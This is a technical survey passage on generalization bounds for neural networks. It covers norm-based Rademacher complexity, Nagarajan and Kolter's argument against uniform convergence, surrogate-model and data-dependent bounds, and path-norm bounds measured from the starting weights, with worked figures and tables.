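The product of norms reflects the actual complexity of the network class. The class in the five-layer example contains networks with a single unit in each hidden layer, which compute 100,000·relu(w·x) or its negative for any w of length 1. Because z = relu(z) − relu(−z), every linear function with a weight vector of length 100,000 is the sum of two such networks. The network class therefore has at least half the complexity of the linear class. For the linear class the formula gives 408, which is too high by a factor of at most √2. So for any 60,000 inputs of length 1, the true complexity of the scores lies between 144 and 1,483, and a better analysis of this class could lower the upper bound by at most a factor of about ten.

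Published lower bounds also contain the product of the norms. Bartlett and colleagues show that for ReLU networks the complexity of the scores is at least a constant times C/√n times the product of the spectral norms. Golowich and colleagues prove a similar result for Frobenius norms, but for networks with more than one layer their construction needs an activation function that does not act on each entry separately. They also show that if only the spectral norms are limited, the complexity must include a factor of √width, which is why the spectral bound needs a second factor such as T.

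Limiting the total size of the weights, as weight decay does, also limits the same product of layer norms. If the squares of all the weights add up to at most μ², the product is at most (μ/√L)^L, which it reaches when every layer has the same norm. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that the necessary sample size grows exponentially with depth under such a limit.

The explicit factor of √L is less firmly established. In the networks with one unit per layer, depth makes no difference once the product is fixed. Golowich and colleagues also proved a bound that does not depend on depth. If the product of the Frobenius norms is limited and the network still computes something non-trivial, at least one layer must be close to rank one. A rank-one layer passes on only a single number, so the network is nearly a shallower network followed by a function of one variable. However, this bound shrinks like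 1/n^(1/4) instead of 1/√n, so at n = 60,000 it could improve on the √L bound only for networks with hundreds of layers. A later refinement, *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023), replaces √L with a sum over layers that can stay bounded as the network gets deeper.

*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the Frobenius norm only for the first layer and uses spectral norms for the rest, and its bound again doesn't depend on the network's size. But the result it builds on requires a sample size that grows like 2^(B²/ε²), where B is the norm limit and ε is the accuracy. With B = 10 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 10,000 before constants and logarithms.

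As with linear models, the losses can be much less complex than the scores. If all the inputs were identical, the scores could be huge, but every network would give all the examples the same score. If the 60,000 inputs are instead mutually perpendicular, two units per hidden layer are enough to fit any labelling. One unit in the first layer responds to the examples labelled plus and the other to those labelled minus, later layers amplify both, and the last layer subtracts one from the other. With all five Frobenius norms at 10, this network reaches a margin of at least 70 on every example. The guarantee is therefore 1.02 for any γ up to 70, even with the exact loss complexity.

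The rest of the slack comes from the difference between the worst network in the class and the trained one. A network stretches its input by the full product of the norms only if each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Random matrices show how rare this is. The weights of a ReLU network with 500 units per layer are often initialized with variance 2/500. Each weight matrix then has a Frobenius norm of about 32 and a spectral norm of about 2.8, but a typical vector keeps roughly its original length after passing through the matrix and the ReLU. Over four layers, the product of the Frobenius norms is about a million and the product of the spectral norms is about 64, while the actual stretch is about 1.

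Training changes the matrices, so this calculation is not conclusive for trained networks. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether an average over the data could replace the worst-case Lipschitz constants of the activation functions in their bound.

### Convolutional networks

Convolutional layers give one reason to expect better bounds. The matrix of a convolutional layer contains a copy of the filter for each position, so with p positions its Frobenius norm is √p times the filter's. A bound for general networks includes this factor for every convolutional layer.

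Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, avoid it by changing the peeling step. Each unit takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer, so they peel one patch at a time, and this step contributes only the filter's norm to the bound. The filters may differ from position to position, as long as each stays within the norm limit. For a network whose filters each take two neighbouring values as input, without overlap, this improves the bound by a factor of 2^(L(L−1)/4), which is 32 for five layers and about 6 million for ten.

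They tested it on two of the ten classes in CIFAR-5m, a set of 6 million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. One network had five layers and about 247,000 weights, and the other had six layers and about 650,000. Training fixed the norms of all layers except the last, and weight decay limited the norm of the last. The table gives ρ/√n, where ρ is the product of the filter norms and the norm of the last layer.

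| Training images | ρ/√n, five layers | Gap, five layers | ρ/√n, six layers | Gap, six layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 4.45 | 0.182 | 12.4 | 0.210 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.013 | 2.98 | 0.014 |
| 182,394 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.61 | 0.002 |

On this evidence, Galanti and colleagues call their bounds "almost non-vacuous", but ρ/√n is only one part of the bound. The theorem also contains a depth factor, about 7 for the five-layer network, and the square root of the product of the patch sizes. A patch has 9 positions in each of the four convolutional layers and 25 in the last layer, so this root is 405. If the colour values of a pixel form a vector of length about 1, the full bound at 182,394 images is roughly 450, whereas the actual gap is 0.003.

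The paper argues that the patch factor is harmless when patches do not overlap and no pixel is much brighter than the average. The product of the patch sizes then equals the number of pixels, and the factor amounts to the length of the whole image. In the tested network the patches overlap, and the product is 160 times the number of pixels. Even without overlap, the factor would be about 32 and the bound about 36. The theorem also assumes that the network fits its training data exactly, but the five-layer network had a training error of about 3% on the larger samples.

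The same numbers give some direct evidence about how much a trained network stretches its inputs. For an image whose pixel vector has length 1, the norms of the five-layer network allow a score as high as about 26,000. The network was trained towards target scores of 0 and 1, and the small training loss means most of its actual scores were close to those values.

Still, the experiment shows that training can limit the product of norms. For the five-layer network, ρ stayed between 64 and 72 with 2,000 or more images. In further tests on MNIST, ρ/√n generally fell as the network got deeper and hardly changed as it got wider. Galanti and colleagues suggest that norm-based bounds did badly in earlier large experiments because of the cross-entropy loss, which keeps increasing the weights after the network has fitted its data. They used squared error instead.

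Truong (2022), in *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning*, goes further and claims a bound below 1. A small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer is trained on 12,665 MNIST images to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The bound on its test error is 0.121 with 95% confidence, while the measured test error is 0.00095. The complexity term contributes 0.081 of the bound, the terms for confidence and the choice of margin contribute 0.033, and the remaining 0.007 is the share of training images with a margin of at most 0.5.

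Truong measures each layer by its largest sum of absolute weights and proves new contraction lemmas for functions with vector outputs. For some activation functions, these lemmas remove the factor of 2 from the peeling step, so the bound has no explicit dependence on depth, though it still multiplies one norm per layer. The bound's small value comes largely from the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function whose Lipschitz constant is 1/4, so three sigmoid layers divide the complexity by 64. With the same weights and an activation function of Lipschitz constant 1, the complexity term would be about 5. This term also grows in proportion to the number of classes, so the claim is limited to problems with few classes.

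The calculation itself is also inconsistent. The reported complexity of 0.00504 implies that the three layers together can stretch differences between inputs by a factor of only about 0.02. The theorem assumes pixel values between −1 and 1, so no output could differ by more than about 0.04 between any two images. But for the network to reach a margin above 0.5 on both zeros and ones, at least one output must change by more than 0.5, so the reported complexity and the margin cannot both be right. A likely cause is the second convolutional layer, where the formula adds up the nine weights of a single filter. In a standard network, each unit in that layer would combine filters from all 32 channels of the previous layer. Counting all of them could raise the complexity term from 0.081 to as much as 2.6, which would make the bound vacuous.

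The compression bound that Wilson cites avoids the product of norms altogether, and it stays well below 1 for all ten classes of CIFAR-10.

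## Bounds that grow as the training set grows

The sample sizes for the five-layer network in the previous section apply only if the norms of its weights stay the same as the training set grows, but in practice the norms can grow too. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured this growth and found that some norm-based bounds rise with more data while the test error falls. They then constructed learning problems in which two-sided uniform convergence gives a nearly vacuous bound even with the best choice of hypothesis class.

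### Norms, bounds and test error on MNIST

Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer, fully connected ReLU networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST training sets of different sizes, using the true labels. Each step of stochastic gradient descent used one image and a learning rate of 0.1, and training stopped once the network classified 99% of its training images with a margin of at least 10. Using the same margin makes the networks comparable and allows γ = 10 in the bounds, with at most 1% of the training images falling below it.

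The test error fell roughly like n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training images, but the distance of the weights from their random starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew in proportion to n. The bounds divide this product by √n, so they would grow like √n if their other factors stayed constant. The spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a closely related bound grew at least as fast as n^0.68.

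The table converts the measured exponents into the effect of having ten times as much data.

| Setting | Test error | Bounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five layers, one image per step, γ = 10 | × 0.37 | × 4.8 |
| The same networks, γ = median training margin | × 0.37 | × 3.0 |
| 32 images per step | × 0.36 | × 0.59 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | × 0.45 | × 0.86 |

Using the median margin helps a little because that margin grows like n^0.2. But half the training images then count as errors, so the bound on test error starts at 0.5 before adding the complexity term.

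The third row shows how much the result depends on the noise in training. Gradients computed from a single image vary more than averages over 32 images. With the larger batches, the bounds fall as the training set grows, though more slowly than the test error. At a fixed sample size of 16,384, the added noise from smaller batches loosened the bounds, raising them by about two orders of magnitude while the test error fell slightly.

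The distance from initialisation and the product of spectral norms also grew faster than n^0.3 when squared error replaced the cross-entropy loss. Belkin and colleagues had found growing norms in kernel machines and traced them to label noise, but the norms in these networks grew even though the MNIST labels were clean.

A bound might be tighter if it measured distance from some point closer to where training ends up. Nagarajan and Kolter tested this by training two networks from the same starting weights on different samples. The distance between the two networks' final weights grew with n much as the distance from initialisation did, so no single reference point can be close to both. Even when both networks trained on the same images in different orders, their final weights were further apart when there were more images. Yet every network on the straight line between two such solutions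 had the same test error as the solutions. Much of the movement in the weights therefore seems to have little effect on how well the network predicts.

### A linear classifier that memorises noise

In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, training can add a great deal to the weights and almost nothing to the test error. Each input has a signal part x₁ and a noise part x₂. The signal part is 2y·u, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part has D independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so its squared length is close to 32. The labels contain no errors, and the signal part alone determines them.

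The classifier predicts the sign of the score w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. Its weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step per example to increase y times the score. With a learning rate of 1, each step adds y·x to the weights. After n examples, w₁ is 2n·u, which points in exactly the right direction, and w₂ is the sum of the training examples' noise parts, each multiplied by that example's label.

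Suppose n = 10,000 and D = 10 million. The margin, y times the score, then has three components.

| Input | Signal | Its own memorised noise | Noise of other training examples | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training example | 4 | +32 | about ±1 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 | about ±1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | about ±1 | about −28 |

Random vectors in 10 million dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the noise in a new example hardly interacts with the memorised noise. The sum of all 10,000 interactions has a standard deviation of about 1, and an error occurs only if the sum falls to −4 or below. The probability of this, which is the test error, is about 0.00004. The training error is 0.

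The last row describes the "bad" dataset, which keeps the signal part and the label of every training example but replaces x₂ with −x₂. The classifier gets all 10,000 of these examples wrong, even though the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original, because a Gaussian vector and its negative have the same distribution.

### Why a smaller class does not help

The ordinary norm-based bound fails here for a familiar reason. The weight vector has length 6√n, or 600, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margins are about 36. With γ = 36 the complexity term is

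2 × 600 × 5.7/(36 × 100) ≈ 1.9

The √n in the weight norm cancels the √n in the denominator, so this figure is the same for every sample size. No other γ brings the guarantee below 1 either, because of the trade-off between complexity and training loss.

Nagarajan and Kolter consider the best class an analyst could choose with full knowledge of the data and the training method, which is the smallest class that could still give a guarantee. A bound with failure probability δ can exclude a set of samples whose total probability is at most δ. The class then contains only the classifiers that training produces from the remaining samples. The bound must hold for every one of these classifiers on every remaining sample, and the tightest bound is the smallest one achievable over all choices of excluded samples.

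The obvious plan is to ignore the bad datasets. But the bad dataset for one classifier is the ordinary training set of another, and there are as many bad datasets as good ones. For a randomly drawn sample, four things could spoil the argument:

- the analyst has ignored the sample;
- the analyst has ignored its reversed version;
- the classifier trained on it has a high test error;
- that classifier gets some of the reversed examples right.

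Each of the four has probability at most δ, so if δ is below 1/4, at least one sample avoids them all. The classifier trained on that sample has a test error of at most some small ε and an error of 1 on a sample that the bound must cover, so the bound is at least 1 − ε. In the example above, the bound is at least 0.99996, while the actual gap is 0.00004. By the theorem, ε can be as small as one likes if D is large enough compared with n.

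The same trick works directly on Rademacher complexity. If we reverse the noise in only a chosen subset of the training examples, the new sample is as likely as the original, and the classifier trained on it misclassifies exactly that subset of the original examples. Training can therefore produce classifiers that make virtually any pattern of errors on a given sample, so R is close to its maximum of 1/2. R was also close to 1/2 for image networks that fit random labels, but that class included networks that predict no better than chance, whereas nearly every classifier in this class has a test error of about 0.00004.

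The noise in the inputs causes all of the bound's looseness. Without the D noise coordinates, training would return w₁ = 2n·u for every sample, and both the actual gap and the tightest bound would be 0. Adding the noise raises the gap to 0.00004 and the bound to almost 1. The proof also depends on the amount of noise. If the noise had a squared length of 2 instead of 32, the reversed examples would have margins of about 4 − 2 = 2, so the classifier would get them right and the proof would no longer work.

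### Neural networks with the same weakness

The linear example uses separate noise coordinates, which real data may not have. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore also trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell whether a point in 1,000 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.1. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, the test error fell like 1/√n.

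To build the bad dataset, they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, even when there were more than 60,000 of them. Points on each sphere are uniformly distributed, so the moved points again have the same distribution as the originals, and the rest of the argument still applies. In plots, the decision boundary bends around each training point far enough to put the nearest point of the other sphere on the wrong side, but it mostly stays between the spheres around new points.

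This result depends on the geometry. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network classified the moved points correctly and the lower bound disappeared. The effect also weakens when the training set is too large relative to the network's width and the number of input dimensions. A third example, an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and a trainable last layer, allows a full proof instead of an experiment.

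From these cases, Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that ordinary deep networks also combine a simple overall boundary with many tiny fluctuations around the training examples. Litman and Guo (2026) develop a related idea in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*. They divide the directions in which a network's training outputs can move into a "signal channel", where training reduces the loss, and a "reservoir", where it does not. They prove that label noise left in the reservoir has no effect on any test prediction. But their theory follows one training run, so it does not provide the uniform bound missing here.

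### How far the theorem reaches

The MNIST experiment shows that certain published bounds grow with the training set in certain settings. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem shows that the tightest possible bound is close to 1 for the problems they constructed, but not for the MNIST networks. The constructed problems also change with the sample size n, since the length of u depends on n and D has to be much larger than n.

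Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem does not cover deep learning in general, although summaries sometimes claim that it does. Leroux and colleagues, for example, write that Nagarajan and Kolter prove that any uniform bound over a fixed set "must be vacuous in deep learning", because such sets contain models that memorise random noise. The argument does not depend on such models, since it still works when every model in the class has a low test error.

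It also does not cover explicit regularisation. Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with, for example, weight decay, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* repeats the caveat. Galanti and colleagues found a stable product of norms in a network trained with weight decay, which is consistent with this.

The theorem also concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between test and training error in both directions. On the bad dataset, the classifier's error is far above its test error, which is harmless for a learner worried about poor test performance. A bound on only the harmful direction, where test error exceeds training error, could still be small, and a later section returns to such one-sided bounds for models that fit their training data exactly. The theorem still applies to Rademacher bounds, although analysts usually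 state them as one-sided, because reversing all the random signs leaves R unchanged, so 2R limits the difference in both directions.

PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average risk of models drawn at random from a distribution, and there are several ways to convert them into bounds for a single model. Nagarajan and Kolter show that two standard conversions have the same problem. With one, the bound in the linear example is again close to 1. With the other, their proof shows only that the bound is at least about e^(−3/2) = 0.22 when the test error is tiny. A bound of 0.22 would still be thousands of times the actual gap, but it would not be vacuous.

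All this is consistent with the classical theorem that a binary classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that learnability in this sense requires success on every distribution, whereas the puzzle about neural networks concerns one training method on one distribution. A method can do well there even if the same class of models would fail on some other distribution.

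### Applying the bound to a surrogate model

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence can fail for the trained model, and apply it to a related model instead. For a trained model h and any such *surrogate* Q, the gap splits into three parts:

gap of h = (risk of h − risk of Q) + gap of Q + (training error of Q − training error of h)

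A good surrogate has somewhat higher training error but belongs to a class with a small uniform bound. That bound controls the middle part, and the other two parts need separate arguments.

In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, a natural surrogate is the classifier with w₂ set to zero. It is the same for every sample, so its uniform bound is 0. Its training error is also 0, which leaves only the difference in risk between the original classifier and the surrogate, 0.00004. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this modified classifier and objected that a bound on it would not fully explain why the original one works. Their objection has merit, because the uniform convergence step is trivial here and the difficult step is showing that the memorised noise rarely affects a new example. Negrea and colleagues say that their method divides generalisation into a part that uniform convergence explains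 and a part that it does not. The two papers agree on the mathematics but differ over how much of the explanation to attribute to uniform convergence.

Negrea and colleagues construct a different example, in which the inputs are strings of zeros and ones and the label depends on whether more than half the digits are ones. The learned classifier is right on every input except those made by flipping every digit of a training input, which it gets wrong unless they are also in the training set. Its training error is 0 and its risk is very small, but it fails on the dataset of flipped inputs, so a uniform bound is close to 1.

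To construct the surrogate, they redraw the first k digits of each training input at random, retrain, and average over the redraws. The redrawn data have the same distribution as the original, so the risk does not change on average. But the surrogate no longer encodes exactly where the opposites are, and its error on each of them falls to about 2^(−k). For strings of 100 digits and 1,000 training examples, their formula bounds the expected gap by about 0.014 if k = 20. The smallest k that brings the bound below 1 is 14.

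This shows that discarding a little information about each example can restore uniform convergence, though the method isn't needed to show that this particular classifier works, since it errs on at most 1,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. Negrea and colleagues also warn that the method becomes circular if taken too far. If one redraws everything, the surrogate no longer depends on the sample and its uniform bound is trivial, but its expected training error is then the same risk that one wanted to bound.

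The other application by Negrea and colleagues is linear regression with noisy labels and more coordinates than examples, where a predictor can fit every label exactly. With squared error, such a predictor's gap is at least the variance of the label noise, so any uniform bound that covers it must be at least that large. Their surrogate is the predictor that the same method would have learned from noise-free labels. Its training error on the noisy labels is close to the noise variance, and so is its risk under suitable conditions on the inputs. Its gap is then small, and uniform convergence can account for it. The noise variance appears instead in the difference between the two predictors' training errors, which is easy to calculate. The surrogate is used only in the proof, since computing it would require the noise-free labels.

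### Classes that depend on the data

Another approach is to let the hypothesis class depend on the sample, so that the bound need not account for a classifier's behavior on datasets that weren't used to train it. The usual Rademacher theorem does not allow this, because its proof swaps training examples with ghost examples, which would change a class chosen from the training examples.

Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*, prove a version for a random set W that depends on the data, such as all the weights that one training run visits. For losses between 0 and 1 and any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

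average largest gap over W ≤ 2·(average R of W) + (K + log(1/δ))/λ + 9λ/(8n)

The averages are over the randomness in training. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of W, given the data, lies from a distribution of sets chosen before seeing the data. With the best λ, the last two terms become

3·√((K + log(1/δ))/(2n))

This is essentially the confidence term of the ordinary theorem with K added under the root. If an analyst cannot choose a good λ in advance, there is a further factor of about 2.

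If W is a fixed class, K is 0 and the bound reduces to the ordinary theorem. If W contains only the final model, its Rademacher complexity is 0 and the penalty comes entirely from K. Between these extremes, a smaller W has lower Rademacher complexity but usually reveals more about the data. The extra term stays below 1 only if K is less than 2n/9, or about 11,000 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

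In the linear example, the extra term is small only if we add enough noise to drown out the signal. K is infinite for a training method that always returns the same weights for the same sample, so we have to add some randomness. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each weight and compare the result with a Gaussian of the same width centred on the noise-free classifier, K is half the squared length of w₂ divided by s², or 16n/s². The extra term is then about 8.5/s for every sample size, so it falls below 1 only when s exceeds 8.5. Noise of that size shifts the scores by about 48, compared with a signal of 4.

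Dupuis and colleagues calculate both terms for *Langevin dynamics*, a form of gradient descent that continuously adds Gaussian noise to the weights. The Rademacher complexity of the path is small because it depends on the number of weights and the training time only through a logarithm. K is much larger. If one compares the path with pure random motion, K equals the squared length of the training gradient, added up over the run and divided by twice the noise variance. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise would halve the extra term if the gradients stayed the same, but in practice the noise also changes the path.

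A better comparison is a process that follows the gradient of the true risk, which is unknown but does not depend on the sample. K then measures only the difference between the true gradient and the training gradient, which tends to shrink as the training set grows. The resulting bound still grows with training time, and it requires the loss to be Lipschitz in the weights, which Dupuis and colleagues concede may be unrealistic for modern deep networks.

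For commonly used optimisers, such as ordinary stochastic gradient descent and Adam, Leroux and colleagues call the dependence term essentially intractable. They describe a 2026 result by Tuci and colleagues that replaces it with a stability assumption, under which exchanging one training example changes the losses along the path by at most a small amount β. The bound on the expected largest gap is then proportional to the cube root of β. If β were 1/n, the bound would fall like n^(−1/3), more slowly than the usual 1/√n. At n = 50,000 it would be at least 0.11, even before counting the complexity of the path.

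## Two-layer networks measured from their starting weights

A hypothesis class can be small without depending on the sample if it is centred on the network's starting weights. The experimenter draws these random weights before using any data, so the ordinary Rademacher theorem applies to the set of networks within a given distance of them. For networks with one hidden layer, this idea has led to bounds that hardly grow with width. One of them, published in April 2026, stays below 1 for networks with up to 268 million weights.

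### Why the distance is smaller than the norm

If a network has 1,024 inputs and its hidden weights start with variance 2/1024, each hidden unit's weight vector has a length of about √2 before training. With m hidden units, the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer is then about √(2m), which is 11 for 64 units and 724 for 262,144 units.

The distance training has to cover need not grow in this way. Suppose the output weights are ±1/√m and we want to raise the score of one input of length 1 by 1. About half the units are active on that input. If each of them moves by 2/√m, towards the input or away from it depending on the sign of its output weight, the score rises by (m/2)·(1/√m)·(2/√m) = 1. The total distance is √(m/2)·2/√m = √2 whatever the width, because a wider network has more active units and each moves less.

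Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, trained two-layer ReLU networks with up to 32,768 hidden units. On CIFAR-10, the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer eventually rose with width, while its distance from initialisation fell. The hidden units' final weights were almost perpendicular to their starting weights in small networks and almost parallel to them in large ones. Test error also fell with width, well beyond the 128 units that were enough to fit all the training labels. A bound based on distance can therefore fall with test error as width grows, whereas a product of norms does not. In Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiments, however, the distance grew with the amount of training data.

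### Moving the centre of the class

Peeling does not work for a class centred on the starting weights. It rescales each row of a weight matrix to length 1, which is valid when the class limits the row's length but not when it limits the row's distance from its starting value.

Neyshabur and colleagues instead bound the contribution of each hidden unit separately. With fixed output weights, the starting network is a single fixed function, which has a Rademacher complexity of 0. Only the change from it matters, and a ReLU unit's output on an input of length 1 cannot change by more than the distance its weights have moved. If the output weights can change as well, they can recombine the untrained hidden units to fit random signs, which adds a second term. For inputs of length 1 and a fixed number of classes, the resulting bound on the gap is

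Õ(‖V‖·(‖W − W₀‖ + ‖W₀‖ₛ)/(γ·√n) + √(m/n))

V holds the output weights, W and W₀ are the final and starting hidden weights, ‖W₀‖ₛ is a spectral norm, and the other two norms are Frobenius norms. The term √(m/n) appears because the proof must cover every combination of limits for the m hidden units. Even without constant factors, this term reaches 1 when there are as many hidden units as training examples. Neyshabur and colleagues suspect that the term is an artefact of the proof. They give another version of the bound that removes it for very wide networks but weakens the first term.

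They computed the bound with all its constants for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The bound kept falling as the networks got wider, even at about 100 million weights, whereas the earlier norm-based bounds eventually rose. But when the bound is written as √(K/n), where n is the number of training examples, the capacity K was much larger than n. The bound was therefore vacuous, and its values were useful only for comparing networks.

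*Explaining generalization in deep learning* asks why training keeps the weights close to their starting values, and whether their distance from those values has a limit that doesn't depend on the network's width. Both questions have answers for very wide two-layer networks.

### Calculating the distance from the labels

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, fix the output weights at ±1/√m and train only the hidden layer, by gradient descent on squared error. If the network is wide enough, each unit moves so little that it stays active on almost the same training inputs throughout. The scores are then nearly linear in the weights. From a small random start, gradient descent approaches the nearest point at which the network fits every label, and the squared distance to that point is approximately

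y′H⁻¹y

where y is the list of n training labels and H is an n × n matrix. For inputs of length 1, its entries are

Hᵢⱼ = (xᵢ·xⱼ)·(π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ))/(2π)

This matrix depends on the inputs and the type of network, but not on the labels or the width. It is a kernel matrix, a table of similarities between training inputs like the one a kernel machine uses.

The rest is a Rademacher argument. The networks within distance B of the start have complexity at most B/√(2n), plus terms that vanish as the width grows. The theorem doubles this, and the training loss is practically zero, so with B² = y′H⁻¹y

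test error ≤ √(2·y′H⁻¹y/n) + O(√(log(n/(λδ))/n))

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H. One can calculate the main term before training the network at all.

The labels affect this term through the eigenvectors of H. Splitting y into its components along them gives

y′H⁻¹y = (component 1)²/λ₁ + … + (component n)²/λₙ

so a component along an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue requires a lot of movement. Such components also take gradient descent longest to fit. On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR, Arora and colleagues found that the true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them. This explains why networks learn random labels more slowly. Experiments on deep networks in *Overparameterization without Overfitting* (2019) gave a similar picture, with most of the true label vector in the directions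 that the network learns quickly and the label noise in the slow ones.

The bound is small for suitable labels. If each label is a linear function β·x of its input, with β of length 1, then √(y′H⁻¹y) is at most 3 for every sample size. The bound's main term is then at most 0.042 at n = 10,000.

### What random labels do to this bound

Arora and colleagues took 10,000 training images from two classes, replaced a chosen share of the training and test labels with random ones, and trained networks with 10,000 hidden units until the loss converged. On both MNIST and CIFAR, the main term of the bound rose with the share of random labels and almost matched the trend of the test error.

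The bound can match the trend and still be uninformative. Every diagonal entry of H is 1/2, so its n eigenvalues add up to n/2 and the average of 1/λᵢ is at least 2. If all the labels are random ±1 values, the average of y′H⁻¹y is the sum of the 1/λᵢ, which is at least 2n. The main term is therefore typically 2 or more, however large the sample. If only a share p of the labels is random, the same reasoning gives at least 2·√(p(2 − p)).

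| Random labels | Lowest possible test error | Main term of the bound, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | depends on the data |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The second column assumes a predictor that correctly predicts the true class of every image. The bound becomes vacuous once about 13% of the labels are random, which means fewer than 7% are wrong.

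This bound changes with label noise, unlike the bound for the class of all networks with a given architecture, and it can increase by more than the actual gap does. With completely random labels, the actual gap is 0.5, so the looseness is at least 1.5. If the bound is below 1 for the true labels, the noise has made it looser, even though the gap has also grown.

The theorem also requires networks far wider than the 10,000 units used in the experiment. The optimisation result behind it requires a width that grows like n⁶, which is 10²⁴ for 10,000 images before counting the other factors. The calculated distance may still be a good approximation at the experiment's width, but the guarantee does not apply there.

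### Weighting each unit's movement

The 2026 bound applies at any width and allows training to change both layers. It replaces the overall distance with a *path-norm*, which multiplies the distance each hidden unit has moved by the size of its output weight:

P = |v₁|·‖w₁ − w₁⁰‖ + … + |vₘ|·‖wₘ − wₘ⁰‖

A unit that moves far adds little to P if it hardly affects the score. P is never larger than the product ‖V‖·‖W − W₀‖ in the earlier bound, and it can be smaller by a factor of √m, for example if all the output weights are equal and only one unit moves. The difference is probably smaller in ordinary training, because the gradient for a unit's weights is proportional to its output weight. Units with the largest output weights therefore tend to move furthest, and when they do, P is close to the product.

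For two classes and inputs of length 1, the Rademacher complexity of the scores satisfies

R ≤ ‖V‖·A/√n + P·(2 + √5 + c·s)/√n

The first term covers what the output layer can do with the untrained hidden units. A is the root mean square length of the hidden layer's output before training, taken over the training inputs. The second term covers the movement of the hidden units. In it, s is at most 1 and is largest when the inputs all point in similar directions. The factor c grows like the square root of log m, from about 8 at 64 units to about 12 at 262,144.

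The proof obtains the second term by dividing the change in each unit's output by the distance the unit has moved. The change in the network's score is then a weighted sum of m normalised functions, with weights that add up to P. The sum's correlation with the random signs is at most P times that of the best single function in it. The width matters only because the best function is chosen from m of them, which contributes a logarithmic factor instead of √m. Dividing by the distance is a problem for units that have barely moved, so the proof treats those separately, and they contribute the √5.

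There is also a lower bound for the class with limits B on ‖W − W₀‖ and ‖V‖ on the output weights. If r is the length of the shortest starting weight vector and B is at least r, then

R ≥ ‖V‖·(B − r)/(4√2·√n) + ‖V‖·A/(2√2·√n)

The first part comes from networks that put the whole output allowance on one unit and move that unit freely. These networks are at least half as complex as a class of linear functions. The second part comes from networks that keep the hidden layer fixed and change only the output weights. The largest P in this class is ‖V‖·B, so when B is well above r the two bounds agree up to constants and a logarithm. The constants are not small, and at the largest width the two bounds on the movement term can differ by a factor of about 90. The lower bound does not apply to a network that has moved less than r.

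### Bounds below 1 on two image tasks

The path-norm bound was tested on two tasks in the paper that introduced it. One was to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart in 13,007 MNIST images, using networks with 64 to 262,144 hidden units. The other was to tell aeroplanes from cars in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using networks with up to 131,072 hidden units. Each network was trained by stochastic gradient descent with batches of 256 images, and every run was repeated with five random seeds. On both tasks, the bound stayed below 1 at every width and changed little with width. The largest network had about 20,000 weights per training image.

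Their comparison with earlier bounds uses the full formula, including the constants and logarithms that the Õ notation hides. For two classes, a ramp loss with γ = 1 and inputs of length 1, it is

gap ≤ (2/√n)·[(‖V‖ + 1)·A + (P + 1)·(2 + √5 + c·s)] + confidence term

The 1 added to each norm comes from rounding the norm up to the next whole number, which lets the bound hold for all networks at once. The confidence term is slightly larger than usual for the same reason.

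Applying the formula to an untrained network shows the effect of the new centre. The table uses n = 13,007, δ = 0.01, and starting weights whose variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer. The middle column uses a standard path-norm bound, which measures each unit's weights from zero.

| Hidden units | Bound measured from zero | Bound measured from the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 0.54 | at most 0.28 |
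| 4,096 | 3.7 | at most 0.39 |
| 262,144 | 29 | at most 1.01 |

The actual gap of an untrained network is within about 0.014 of zero for 99% of samples, so even the better bound is loose before training begins. At 64 units, most of the 0.28 comes from rounding the path-norm up from 0 to 1. At 262,144 units, two thirds of the total comes from the untrained hidden units, because A has grown to 16. If the hidden weights start with variance 2/m, A stays near 1 and the bound at the largest width is at most 0.38. In the published experiments, the term from the untrained hidden units did not grow with the width, which fits the 2/m scaling better.

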